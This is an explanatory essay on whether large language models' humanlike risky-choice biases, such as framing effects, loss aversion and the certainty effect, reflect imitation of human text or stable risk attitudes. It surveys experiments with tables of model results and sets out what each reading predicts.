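# Whether language models' humanlike risky-choice biases reflect imitation or dispositions of their own

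## The question and the concepts it uses

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. When researchers ask these models to choose between a safe option and a gamble, the models often favor the same options people do, including in ways that psychologists count as errors. Researchers disagree about why this happens and how much the choices reveal about the model.

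Suppose a storm threatens 600 units of municipal equipment. One plan saves 200 units for certain. The other has a 1-in-3 chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none. Described in terms of losses, the first plan loses 400 units for certain, and the second has a 1-in-3 chance of losing nothing and otherwise loses everything. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave six models this problem and three similar ones, many times in each wording. When the models had no other material to read, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in every run under the gain wording and in 38% of runs under the loss wording. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick went from 84% to 5%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted least, by 27 percentage points.

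Has GPT-4.1 shown a preference here, or has it continued a text about how people choose? On the imitation reading, a model's biased choice reproduces human behavior described in its training text or prompt. On the disposition reading, the model tends to choose in a certain way across wordings, tasks and occasions, and this tendency predicts new choices. The question does not arise for every model. All six of these answered directly, but Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 comparison by Ge and colleagues in which wording had little effect on models that reason before answering.

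### One gamble, three choosers

A gamble that pays 20 tokens with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise has an expected value, or average payoff over many plays, of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10 tokens. Its certainty equivalent is the sure amount that the chooser finds exactly as good as the gamble. To estimate it, an experimenter can offer a sure amount in place of the gamble, starting at 5 tokens and adding one token at a time until the chooser accepts.

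Suppose three choosers are offered a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, and they switch to a sure amount at 7, 10 and 12 tokens. The first is risk-averse, because they will give up as much as 3 tokens of expected value to avoid uncertainty. The second is risk-neutral. The third is risk-seeking, because they would turn down a sure 11 tokens to take the gamble. A chooser's risk attitude is how much expected value they will give up to avoid or take on uncertainty. As a share of expected value, it is (certainty equivalent − expected value) / expected value, where the certainty equivalent is the amount at which the chooser switches. This gives −30%, 0 and +20% for the three choosers.

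The gamble comes from *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* by Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), who offered models each sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens 50 times and estimated the switching point from the answers. GPT-4.1's estimate was 7.57, not far from the most cautious of the three choosers. They count an estimate of 9.49 as risk-neutral. This makes sense because the offers go up in whole tokens, so a model that gambles against 9 and accepts 10 could be indifferent anywhere in between, and the estimate lands near the middle.

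An early switch can have causes other than dislike of risk. Someone who needs 7 tokens for the bus and has no use for more will also take the sure 7. Economists would attribute that choice to the falling value of extra tokens, which Mikaelson and colleagues did not try to separate from dislike of risk. They do distinguish stability from consistency. A choice is stable if it stays the same under small changes, such as reordering the options, and consistent if it also stays the same under larger ones, such as replacing tokens with dollars or making a human the beneficiary instead of the model. Inconsistency can be sensible, since most people would want an adviser to take fewer chances with their pension than with a board game, but it makes the chooser harder to predict from a single test.

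### The human biases

A framing effect is a change in choice caused by describing the same outcomes as losses instead of gains. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. Of 152 students who read that one programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% chose it over a 1-in-3 chance of saving everyone. Of another 155 who read that 400 people would die under the same programme, 22% chose it.

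Loss aversion means giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. The usual measure is the ratio lambda (λ), where 1 means equal weight. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) estimate it from coin tosses. Suppose a person would win $6 on tails, and will play if heads costs $4 but not if it costs $5. Then λ lies between 6/5 and 6/4, and Yechiam and Tarabeih take the midpoint, 1.35. Researchers disagree about how loss-averse people are on average. The paper quotes three meta-analyses with estimates of 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07, and Yechiam co-wrote the one with the lowest figure. A model with a λ near 1 may therefore be more like people than the textbooks suggest.

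The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a run of one result in a game of pure chance makes the opposite result more likely, as when a roulette player bets on black because the last five spins came up red. Loss chasing is betting to recover losses, as when a gambler who is £50 down doubles the next bet to win it back. Win chasing is betting again with winnings, as when a gambler who is £50 up stakes the £50 on another spin. Researchers look for both when they let models play simulated slot machines. The fallacy and chasing often occur together, but a player can chase losses while knowing that past spins don't affect the next one.

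The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue a course of action because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a company has spent 90% of the budget for a new aircraft when a rival brings out a better and cheaper one. Managers show the effect if they spend the last 10% because so much money has already gone in, but not if they spend it because finishing costs little and the aircraft will still sell. A fair test has to distinguish these two reasons.

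Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to account for several of these patterns at once. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as final totals. The value of a prospect that yields x with probability p and y with probability q is w(p)v(x) + w(q)v(y), where v is the value a person places on an outcome and w is the weight a probability carries in the decision. The value curve flattens as gains or losses grow, and it is steeper for losses, which is called loss aversion. The flattening explains much of the disease problem. Saving 200 people feels more than a third as good as saving 600, so people choose the sure option when the outcomes are described as lives saved. When the same outcomes are described as deaths, people choose the gamble, because losing 400 feels more than two thirds as bad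 as losing 600. The weights are also curved, in that people overweight small probabilities and underweight larger ones. The overweighting may help to explain why people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If both curves were straight lines, wording would make no difference. Curved weights can also lead people to violate the independence axiom, the rule that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, should not reverse the preference between them.

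Such choices can lose people money. Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two decisions together, one about gains and one about losses, and 73% picked a combination that pays $10 less than another whether luck is good or bad. Only 3% picked the better one. When the experimenters added up the payoffs and offered the two combinations directly, everyone chose the better one.

### How a model arrives at an answer

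In pretraining, developers train a model to predict what comes next in books, articles, code and forum posts. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Anthropic, which makes Claude, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that this takes some understanding of people. Continuing a story about two rivals for a job, for example, requires working out what each rival wants. They compare the model at this stage to an author who can write many characters. In post-training, developers give the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust it towards the replies they prefer. Marks and colleagues propose that this phase mostly refines one character, the Assistant, which users then interact with. They are unsure how complete this account is.

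A persona is the character a model speaks and chooses as. Training can set it, and so can the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the user's question. The system prompt in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment opened with "You are a participant in a decision-making study." A defender of the imitation reading could fairly object that this sentence casts the model as an experimental subject, although it doesn't name a particular experiment.

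The model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next word, or piece of a word, and the software then draws one. Because of this process, called sampling, the same prompt can produce "A" on one run and "B" on the next. Chandramouli and Gernand ran every version of every problem 30 times under each condition. GPT-4.1's 38% is therefore a rough estimate of how likely one model is to pick the sure option, averaged over four problems, not the share of a group of separate choosers who picked it.

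A model can seem almost immune to framing if we count only its top choices, even when the probabilities behind them shift considerably. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns its top choice together with the probability of each option. On the original framing problem, Jev took the sure option in 100% of responses under gains and 97% under losses, a far smaller effect than in humans. Yet the probability it gave to the gamble rose by 34 points on average.

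### What each reading predicts

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, argues that a model can produce the response pattern of a human bias without having the bias. It may have recognised a famous experiment and produced the behaviour expected of subjects, or it may be repeating memorised results. The latter is a case of contamination, the presence of a test or its known human results in a model's training text. Bose's remedy is to run the same task in a named condition, where the prompt identifies the psychological experiment, and a blind condition, where it does not. The design crosses these conditions with textbook or invented content and with a sentence that sets a persona. The table shows what to expect from such changes under each of the two readings.

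| What changes | Imitation reading | Disposition reading |
|---|---|---|
| The wording, with the outcomes kept the same | The choice follows whatever human behaviour the new words call to mind, so paraphrases may differ widely | The choice holds, or loss wording shifts it by about the same amount in every paraphrase |
| The disguise: the prompt no longer names the experiment | The bias shrinks or vanishes if it depended on recognising the experiment | The bias is about as strong in the blind condition as in the named one |
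| The persona | The bias moves to whatever texts say such a character would do | The model's usual tendency still shows through |
| The task, which is now unfamiliar | The bias appears only where the task resembles something people have written about | Earlier measurements predict the new choices |
| The price of the bias | Plain copying goes on however much it costs | The bias lasts up to a price that earlier choices reveal, then stops |

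The first row is harder to apply than it looks, because a readiness to gamble when outcomes are described as losses could itself be a disposition, one that people seem to have. But a framing effect does rule out a single certainty equivalent that stays the same however the outcomes are described.

Bose holds that only the blind condition can test for a standing disposition. This seems right, since in the named condition the model may just be following the label. But a bias that persists in the blind condition could still come from imitation. The model may have picked up the habits of ordinary people rather than the results of laboratory studies, or it may have learned the general pattern that people gamble to avoid losses and applied it to invented cases.

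Yechiam and Tarabeih contrast plain copying ("LLM see, LLM do") with copying that weakens when it sacrifices too much expected value. The second kind is close to a disposition, but the disposition reading also requires predicting in advance how much expected value the model will give up. For example, a model that switches from a gamble to a sure payment at 7 tokens should accept a sure 8 and refuse a sure 5, and it should choose in much the same way when the tokens are replaced with dollars.

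A third view attributes the biases to the persona, the character the model is playing. Like those who favor the imitation reading, its defenders expect the model's choices to change with the persona, but they expect those choices to stay consistent across wordings and tasks while the persona stays the same. Researchers can't distinguish this view from the disposition reading unless they vary the persona.

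A steady choice also doesn't have to reflect a taste for or against risk. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models look stable because they increasingly calculate expected values and pick the option with the higher one, and this calculation gives the same answer however the question is phrased. A model that did this reliably in new tasks would have a kind of disposition, but hardly a humanlike bias.

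### Where a tendency came from, and whether the model has it

Writers on this subject often treat two questions as one. The first is whether a model's humanlike bias in risky choices came from human text, post-training or somewhere else. The second is whether the model now chooses this way reliably, including in unfamiliar situations.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) provides evidence on the first. The researchers finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on their own and each other's instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination, and scored the results on 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining resembled one another more than models with the same instruction data. The clusters were loose. Grouping by pretraining gave a separation score of 0.104 on a scale that runs up to 1, compared with 0.028 for grouping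 by instruction data. A second pair of models showed the same pattern. All of these models are small and old by current standards, but for models of that kind, at least, the pattern of biases seems to come mainly from pretraining.

That supports the imitation reading less than it may appear to. A child picks up an accent by copying the people nearby, but the accent is still the child's own and turns up in sentences none of them has ever spoken. A bias that began in human text could likewise have become a settled feature of the model, or it could appear only when a prompt calls up the right passage. Itzhak and colleagues make a related distinction between latent bias, an internal pattern that they suppose pretraining creates, and observed bias, which appears in the model's answers.

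A model's choices can show a consistent attitude to risk without showing where that attitude came from. Mikaelson and colleagues found that four leading models grew more cautious as the stakes rose from $10 to $10 million, but could not say whether the models had learned this from human behaviour or from post-training that rewards caution. Money-pump arguments concern series of trades that are each acceptable to the chooser but together leave it worse off for certain. These arguments depend only on whether a model has the habit of accepting such trades, because the loss is the same wherever the habit came from.

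## The case that models reproduce described human behaviour

The argument for imitation starts from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text that people wrote. People often write about their choices, explaining on forums why they are holding on to a falling share or telling friends to accept a settlement instead of going to court. Psychologists have also published experiments on risky choice for half a century, often printing the original problems in full with the percentage of people who chose each option. To predict this text well, a model must predict the biased choices as well as the sensible ones. When a researcher then asks it to choose between a sure payment and a gamble, it continues the text with what a person would probably pick. This explanation doesn't require the model to have any attitude to risk.

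Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, suggest that a model could learn a cognitive bias from text that never describes it, much as it learns social stereotypes. A model can learn to expect philosophers to be men from books that never say so, if men's names and the word "philosopher" appear together often enough. Framing effects could arise the same way. A treatment with a 10% mortality rate is as good as one with a 90% survival rate, but people presumably write about survival in more hopeful terms, so a model that has learned those patterns will favour the second. Dentella and colleagues offer this explanation as background to an argument about whether developers should remove such biases, and they don't test it.

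A model could therefore be copying how ordinary people write, the results psychologists report, or both. These sources can disagree, as they do over loss aversion, so it matters which one defenders of the imitation reading mean.

### Early tests on GPT-3

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, gave GPT-3 twelve well-known problems from psychology. It answered six correctly and made typical human mistakes on the other six. But GPT-3's training data probably included many of these problems, and small changes to them produced strange answers. In one puzzle, a bat costs $1.00 more than a ball, and people tend to say, wrongly, that the ball costs 10 cents. When Binz and Schulz changed the wording so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3's answer was still 10 cents.

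The largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance but worse than people on more than 13,000 gambles that a program had written out. On a separate set of paired problems, it showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in people. It had a framing effect, it preferred guaranteed outcomes to slightly better gambles, and it treated the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance as more important than the difference between 41% and 42%. Simple copying does not easily explain why it showed only three of the biases, because the same research describes all six.

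In their preprint, Binz and Schulz wrote that the famous problems could not show whether GPT-3 was repeating its training text or reasoning, and that some of its other results might indicate more than repetition. Yechiam and Tarabeih credit them with the stronger view that models just do what their training text describes people doing.

### Copying from the prompt

Researchers can't easily remove every description of human choice from a large model's training text and retrain the model. Yechiam and Tarabeih instead put descriptions of human behavior into the prompt and checked whether the model's choices followed them. They tested ChatGPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-72B, running 100 separate sessions per model in each condition.

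The first study used two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with equal value and a 1:1 exchange rate. In half the sessions, the prompt reported that people preferred Tenits, choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, for example. In the other half, the currencies were swapped. The models then chose between a lottery equally likely to pay 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas and a sure sum in one currency. When the sure sum was 10, the models followed the reported preference in 37.5% of sessions, taking the sum in the popular currency but not in the other. When the sure sum was 5, they did so in 17.0%.

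The second number is in some ways more striking. The currencies are interchangeable, so the lottery is worth 10 whichever way it comes out. A model that takes 5 instead is certain to lose half the money, yet models did this in about one session in six to get a currency that other people liked. However, plain copying would have produced no drop at all, so the result fits Yechiam and Tarabeih's cost-sensitive alternative better.

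It can be reasonable to follow other people's choices, since they may know something about Tenits that the prompt leaves out. The second study tried to rule this out with a prompt reporting that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 413 Tenits to 407 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would also choose the larger sums, so these choices don't show a preference for Tenits. Both models still favored the currency that people had chosen, about as strongly as before. (Yechiam and Tarabeih give two effect sizes for the first study, 0.61 and 0.82, but the second study's 0.72 falls between them.) In every session, ChatGPT's written answer treated the choices as evidence of a human preference.

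Yechiam and Tarabeih are right that this inference is illogical. However, the prompt also said that people "tend to treat them differently", and then gave four examples in which people always ended up with the same currency, so a human reader might well have made the same inference.

The third study examined loss aversion. The prompt described an experiment in which people could accept or reject each of six coin tosses. Each toss paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. In one version, the participants were loss-averse. Only half accepted a possible loss of $3, and 60% rejected a possible loss of $5. In the other version, they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted even the toss that risked $6 to win $6. The prompt gave the number of participants as either 10,583 or 43. The models then accepted or rejected the same six tosses themselves.

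| Average λ | Loss-averse people, 10,583 | Loss-averse people, 43 | Gain-seeking people, 10,583 | Gain-seeking people, 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1.257 | 1.218 | 1.072 | 1.072 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.742 | 1.742 | 0.940 | 0.929 |

The number of participants made almost no difference to either model, even though 43 people who turn down a bet could simply be an unusual group, whereas if 10,583 people turn it down, there may be something wrong with the bet.

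Qwen's average λs almost match what pure copying would produce for both groups. A pure copier does whatever most of the described people did, and accepts when they were evenly split. After reading about the loss-averse group, it would accept a possible loss of $3 and reject one of $4, which gives a λ of (6/4 + 6/3)/2 = 1.75. After reading about the gain-seeking group, it would accept a loss of $6 and reject one of $7, which gives a λ of (6/7 + 6/6)/2 = 0.93. ChatGPT moved in the same direction but much less.

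In a follow-up, Yechiam and Tarabeih had ChatGPT answer for all the lotteries together instead of one after another. The description of other people now affected its choices only where the possible gain and loss were equal, so copying did not lower the average payoff.

In the fourth study, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models either no text or the title and abstract of one of the three meta-analyses of human loss aversion mentioned earlier, then offered them coin tosses with losses of up to $10. ChatGPT's average λ was 1.09 with no text, 1.79 with the abstract that put human loss aversion at 1.96, and 1.04 with the abstract that put it at 1.07. Qwen's average differed less between the same two abstracts, at 1.17 and 1.05. When ChatGPT read the full papers, the gap narrowed but remained, with averages of 1.52 and 1.08.

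Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that papers about biases can become self-fulfilling prophecies. Although the abstract with the largest effect presented loss aversion as a departure from rational choice, ChatGPT's choices still shifted towards it.

### From the prompt to the training text

The fourth study has the largest shift in ChatGPT's choices, but it is weak evidence about where biases come from because its prompt told the models to answer "using *only* the information provided below." A person given that instruction and an abstract saying that people weigh losses twice as heavily as gains might reasonably answer as those people would. Their answers would follow the instruction and tell us little about how they gamble. The first three studies did not include the instruction, so they are better evidence that models copy described behaviour without being told to.

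Even so, all four studies are about copying from the prompt. A description directly above the question is likely to influence the answer more than the same description would as one of billions of documents in pretraining. ChatGPT's training data must have described prospect theory thousands of times. If that text worked in the same way as text in the prompt, ChatGPT should have been loss-averse with no text added, but its λ in that condition was 1.09, where 1 means no loss aversion.

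That number may not reflect any loss aversion. A chooser who weighs gains and losses equally will accept a coin toss that wins $6 or loses $5, reject one that wins $6 or loses $7, and be indifferent when both amounts are $6. If they decline that last toss, the formula gives (6/6 + 6/5)/2 = 1.1. ChatGPT's default is therefore about what we would expect from a model that accepts a bet only if its average payoff is above zero. The studies show how to make ChatGPT loss-averse, but it had very little loss aversion by default.

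Both models date from 2024, but newer ones look similar in this respect. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on gambles for up to £12. Their estimates of the loss-aversion coefficient λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, below the 2.25 that the classic work on prospect theory reported for people. So the models do not reproduce the textbook level of loss aversion, though they come closer to the lower estimates for people.

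Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how winning or losing various amounts would feel, on a scale from −50 to +50. In an earlier experiment with the same design, people had rated gains and losses about equally strongly. When the models rated each outcome in a separate prompt, eight of the nine rated gains more strongly than losses at every amount. Gemini 3 Flash put large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only about halfway to the bottom. A version of Llama 3.1 with no post-training also tended to rate gains more strongly, averaging about +41 for winning £5 and −32 for losing it. Marks and Vollberg treat the Llama result as preliminary because they could not rerun the model with their corrected prompts.

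Neither psychologists' reports nor the human ratings would lead us to expect this. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the models may have learned it from language itself, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. This would still be imitation, but of how people talk rather than how they choose or feel. Nobody has yet compared the ratings with the text the models learned from.

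If this explanation is right, the imitation reading can still be defended but is harder to test. Defenders can attribute loss aversion to psychology papers, its absence to textbooks on expected value, and its opposite to cheerful vocabulary. To predict anything, they need to say beforehand which texts a model will follow in a given task. Yechiam and Tarabeih could do this because they wrote the relevant text themselves.

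Models are also not very good at copying people's choices between gambles, even when asked to. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared real people's lottery choices with those of GPT-4o and o1-mini, two OpenAI models instructed to simulate them. Both models were more risk-averse than the people. They did worse in Chinese than in English, although Chinese was closer to the respondents' everyday language. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of Google's Gemma-2-9B, neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory matched the overall pattern of the model's choices. These mismatches don't rule out imitation, but the case for it rests largely on the resemblance between models and people, so it is weaker where the resemblance is poor.

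Better performance on bias tests doesn't necessarily count against imitation. According to *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), the latest commercial models no longer make the errors that earlier studies reported on classic tests, perhaps because they recognise the problems. A textbook that describes a famous mistake usually gives the right answer too, so a model could be repeating that answer, which would also be contamination.

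### Pretraining or finetuning?

If biases come from human text, they should depend on which text a model learns from. Two sets of experiments compare the huge general collection used in pretraining with the much smaller one used in finetuning, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) compared pretrained models with versions that had been instruction-tuned, meaning trained on examples of requests and good answers. One of the GPT-3 versions had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. One test, for the certainty effect, offered a choice between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. A second question multiplied both probabilities by four, giving a choice between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a sure $3,000. The larger prize has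 the higher expected value in both questions ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000), but many people switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. This switch violates the independence axiom, because each option in the first question is its counterpart in the second mixed with a 75% chance of nothing.

The bias score is the share of answers that favor the $3,000 option when it is certain, minus the share that favor it when it is not. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00. A successor with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one also trained on human feedback scored 0.67. Mistral-7B went from 0.03 to 0.29 after instruction tuning. A smaller rise in Google's T5 model, from 0.09 to 0.17, was not statistically significant. Based on these scores, finetuning looks like the source of the bias.

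But a model can have a tendency and not show it in a format that it handles badly. Some prompts in the 2023 experiments began with a few unrelated choices, such as one between a white shirt and a black one, to show the model what an answer should look like. With these examples, pretrained Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above the tuned version's score without them. The original GPT-3 showed no similar rise. At least for Mistral, the bias may have come from pretraining, and instruction tuning may have taught the model to answer the question.

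In 2023, Itzhak and colleagues left open the question of where the models' biases came from. To settle it, they later designed a cross-tuning experiment that swapped the instruction data of OLMo and T5, two models whose developers had published the training data and recipes. OLMo's instruction data came from Tulu-2, a collection of dialogues, and T5's from Flan, which covers more than a thousand language tasks. Some biases varied a lot between runs that differed only in the random seed. With Tulu-2, OLMo's preference for the status quo was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1. Averages over the three runs were steadier and correlated moderately with the scores of the developers' finetuned versions (0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5).

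The models grouped by pretraining overall, but the individual biases are less uniform. The table gives average scores from Itzhak and colleagues for the four biases most directly related to risky choice and sunk costs. They treat scores between −0.088 and 0.088 as indistinguishable from zero.

| Bias | OLMo + Tulu-2 | OLMo + Flan | T5 + Tulu-2 | T5 + Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
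| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The size of the framing effect varies with pretraining, since it is large in OLMo and small in T5 with either instruction dataset. Loss aversion varies with the instruction data, and both models show it after training on Tulu-2 but not after Flan. The models show hardly any escalation of commitment, a form of the sunk-cost effect.

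Even the framing result needs some caution. To save money, the researchers updated only a small set of added weights and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. In the developers' own fully finetuned versions, framing scores were 0.35 for OLMo and 0.44 for T5, so the large difference between the two models had disappeared. The overall grouping by pretraining is better supported than any single row of the table.

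OLMo and T5 differ in architecture (the internal design of the network) as well as in pretraining text, and swapping their instruction data cannot separate the effects of the two. A survey, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), cites the cross-tuning study as evidence that models inherit biases from human errors in their training data, which goes somewhat beyond what the experiment showed. The survey also lists architecture as a separate cause, because the way models process words in sequence can make them favor options in certain positions regardless of their training text. Llama 2 and Mistral, the second pair of models that showed the same grouping, are much more alike in design. This makes training text a more likely explanation, but a direct test would train one design on different collections of text.

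Finetuning can still change how consistently a model chooses. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) found that open models' risk tolerance was more reproducible after post-training. Instruction-tuned models fitted standard economic theories of choice, while pretrained models and those trained on human feedback did not. The instruction-tuning result is hard to reconcile with the 2023 finding that instruction tuning strengthens a violation of the independence axiom, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

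### Could the biases come from arithmetic?

One experiment controlled all of its model's training data. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a very small language model (about 10 million parameters) on a million equations such as 30 × 0.79 − 261 × 0.83 = −192.93. A person would need to do sums like these to compare gambles by expected value. The training data contained no sentences, and therefore no descriptions of people.

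Zhu and colleagues then found that the model's internal representations of money and probability followed curves like those in prospect theory, with a best-fitting λ of 1.4. Using these representations, the researchers could account for 70.8% of the variation in human choices across a large set of gambles, compared with 51.5% for prospect theory.

If practice at arithmetic can produce humanlike curves, then a resemblance between models and people doesn't prove that the models copied people. Both might handle numbers in a similarly approximate way. In the same tests, when Llama 3 70B read the gambles in words, its choices explained only 14.2% of the variation in people's choices, even though it was trained on so much human text.

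The arithmetic model doesn't make choices, however. The researchers had to fit its representations to human data before they could predict anything, and a flexible enough fit can produce human patterns from representations that contain little of them. The training numbers also reflected human life. The humanlike curves were clearest when amounts appeared in the equations as often as they do in British bank debits, and probabilities as often as English phrases express them. With evenly spread numbers, the model predicted human choices almost as well (69.3%), but its curves were less like those of prospect theory. The experiment shows that a model can acquire something like the shape of human choices without being trained on descriptions of them. Whether this happens in large models, which are trained on both descriptions and arithmetic, is unknown.

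### A learned tendency can still be the model's own

Even if models acquired their risky-choice biases through imitation, those biases could still be their own. A woman whose parents lost their savings in a bank failure may keep her money in cash for the rest of her life. We call her cautious even though we know why she is, because the description helps us predict what she will do with an inheritance or a risky job offer, neither of which her parents ever mentioned.

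Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, report that finetuning can give a model a risk attitude chosen in advance. If that attitude also governed choices unlike the training examples, it would be odd to deny that the model had it just because an engineer trained it in.

Defenders of the imitation reading have a good answer to this. The woman with the cash learned one attitude to risk, but a model learns many. Its training text includes writing by retired teachers who avoid the stock market and by day traders who borrow to buy options, and it must be able to continue either. On this view, an experiment measures whichever attitude the prompt elicits. Those who attribute the tendency to the character the model is playing agree with much of this, but they think training can settle the model on one character with steady habits.

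Qwen's coin-toss choices support the view that models reproduce the human behaviour described to them. Its loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was 1.74 after it read about one group of 43 strangers and 0.93 after it read about another, and we would hardly call a person loss-averse if their choices changed that easily. ChatGPT's choices fit this view less well. Reading about loss-averse people made it more cautious, but after it read about gain-seeking people its λ was 1.07, almost the same as when it had read nothing. Most of those gain-seeking people had accepted a toss to win or lose $6, but ChatGPT usually turned it down.

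## The case that models have stable risk attitudes

A disposition is a tendency that shows itself under the right conditions. A glass is fragile, for example, if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Some philosophers think that beliefs and desires are dispositions too, and *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies their accounts to AI systems. Robert Stalnaker defines the two together. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. Taking an umbrella to work shows that a woman expects rain only if she also wants to stay dry.

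Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett start instead from how an observer interprets behavior. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent that has them predicts its behavior well. None of these accounts requires a brain or any particular machinery. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, so a system with only the right behavior and thinking would be a borderline case of belief. Representationalists, who are probably the majority, require something inside the head that stands for what the person believes or wants.

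Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's main examples are language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way of making plans. One agent in a simulated town had the goal of throwing a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there, and all those conversations are hard to explain without mentioning the party. But the agent's goal was written in its memory in plain English. A chatbot answering a question about a gamble usually has no such note about risk, so the case for a risk attitude has to rest on the pattern of its choices.

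On these accounts, a good test should cover choices in many circumstances, because a disposition covers what a chooser would do as well as what it has done. It should also measure the chooser's beliefs, because someone who turns down a gamble may dislike risk or may think the odds are worse than they are.

In an early test, *Quantifying Risk Propensities of Large Language Models*, Zeng, Liang and colleagues (2024) gave models a 50-item questionnaire on how likely they were to do various risky things. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 38 and 40 out of 100 and a small Llama model scored between 58 and 64, so the scores were steady and the two models clearly differed. However, the items asked about things like smoking a pack of cigarettes a day, and we can't compare a model's answers to such questions with its behavior.

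### Separating perceived risk from the decision

Two nurses may agree that a patient's danger is 60 out of 100 and still disagree about whether to send the patient straight to a doctor. They differ in how they respond to the risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences of this kind in six models and 100 people, using three tasks.

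In the first task, the chooser flies a drone across a grid while a hidden wind pushes it off course. Afterwards, the chooser rates how dangerous the environment was, from 0 to 100. Sun and colleagues measure caution by how often the chooser corrected course instead of pressing on towards the goal. In the second task, the chooser watches a simulated patient's vital signs change, rates the patient's risk and assigns one of five levels of urgency. In the third, it reads the recent prices of three assets, rates the risk in the market and divides its money among them. Putting more money into the most volatile asset counts as a bolder decision.

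Sun and colleagues sorted the decisions in each task into five categories, from 1 for the most cautious to 5 for the boldest. They then fitted a curve, E(x), which gives a model's average category at each danger rating x, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Their measure of risk attitude is the area under the curve:

A = ∫₀¹ E(x) dx

It runs from 1 to 5, and a higher value means bolder decisions on average across all the danger ratings. A separate number, the slope, measures how sharply decisions change as perceived danger rises.

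Most models made similar decisions when given the same situation repeatedly with no memory of earlier trials. When its danger ratings were similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common category in 99.7% of trials, averaged over the tasks. Grok 4 averaged 80.3%, but only 66% in the triage task. Qwen3-Max's decisions were steady, but its beliefs about danger varied. In the drone task, the standard deviation of its danger ratings was about half their average under unchanged conditions.

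If models have stable risk attitudes, a model that is cautious in one task should also be cautious in the others. The table ranks the models from most cautious (1) to least cautious (6).

| Model | Triage | Investment | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

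Five of the six models rank in the same order of risk-taking on the drone, triage and investment tasks. The exception is Grok 4, which takes the most risk of the six in the drone task and the least in the other two. Sun and colleagues measure agreement between rankings with a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair. With all six models included, the correlation is 1.00 between triage and investment but 0.33 between the drone task and each of the others, a value that is not statistically significant.

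The five models' consistent order is unlikely to be luck, even though dropping a model after seeing the results is usually suspect. If each task ranked the six models at random, the chance that any five would come in the same order in all three tasks is at most 1 in 2,400. Something about these five models does seem to persist across tasks. But with an exception as large as Grok 4 in a sample of six, the results can't support a claim about language models in general.

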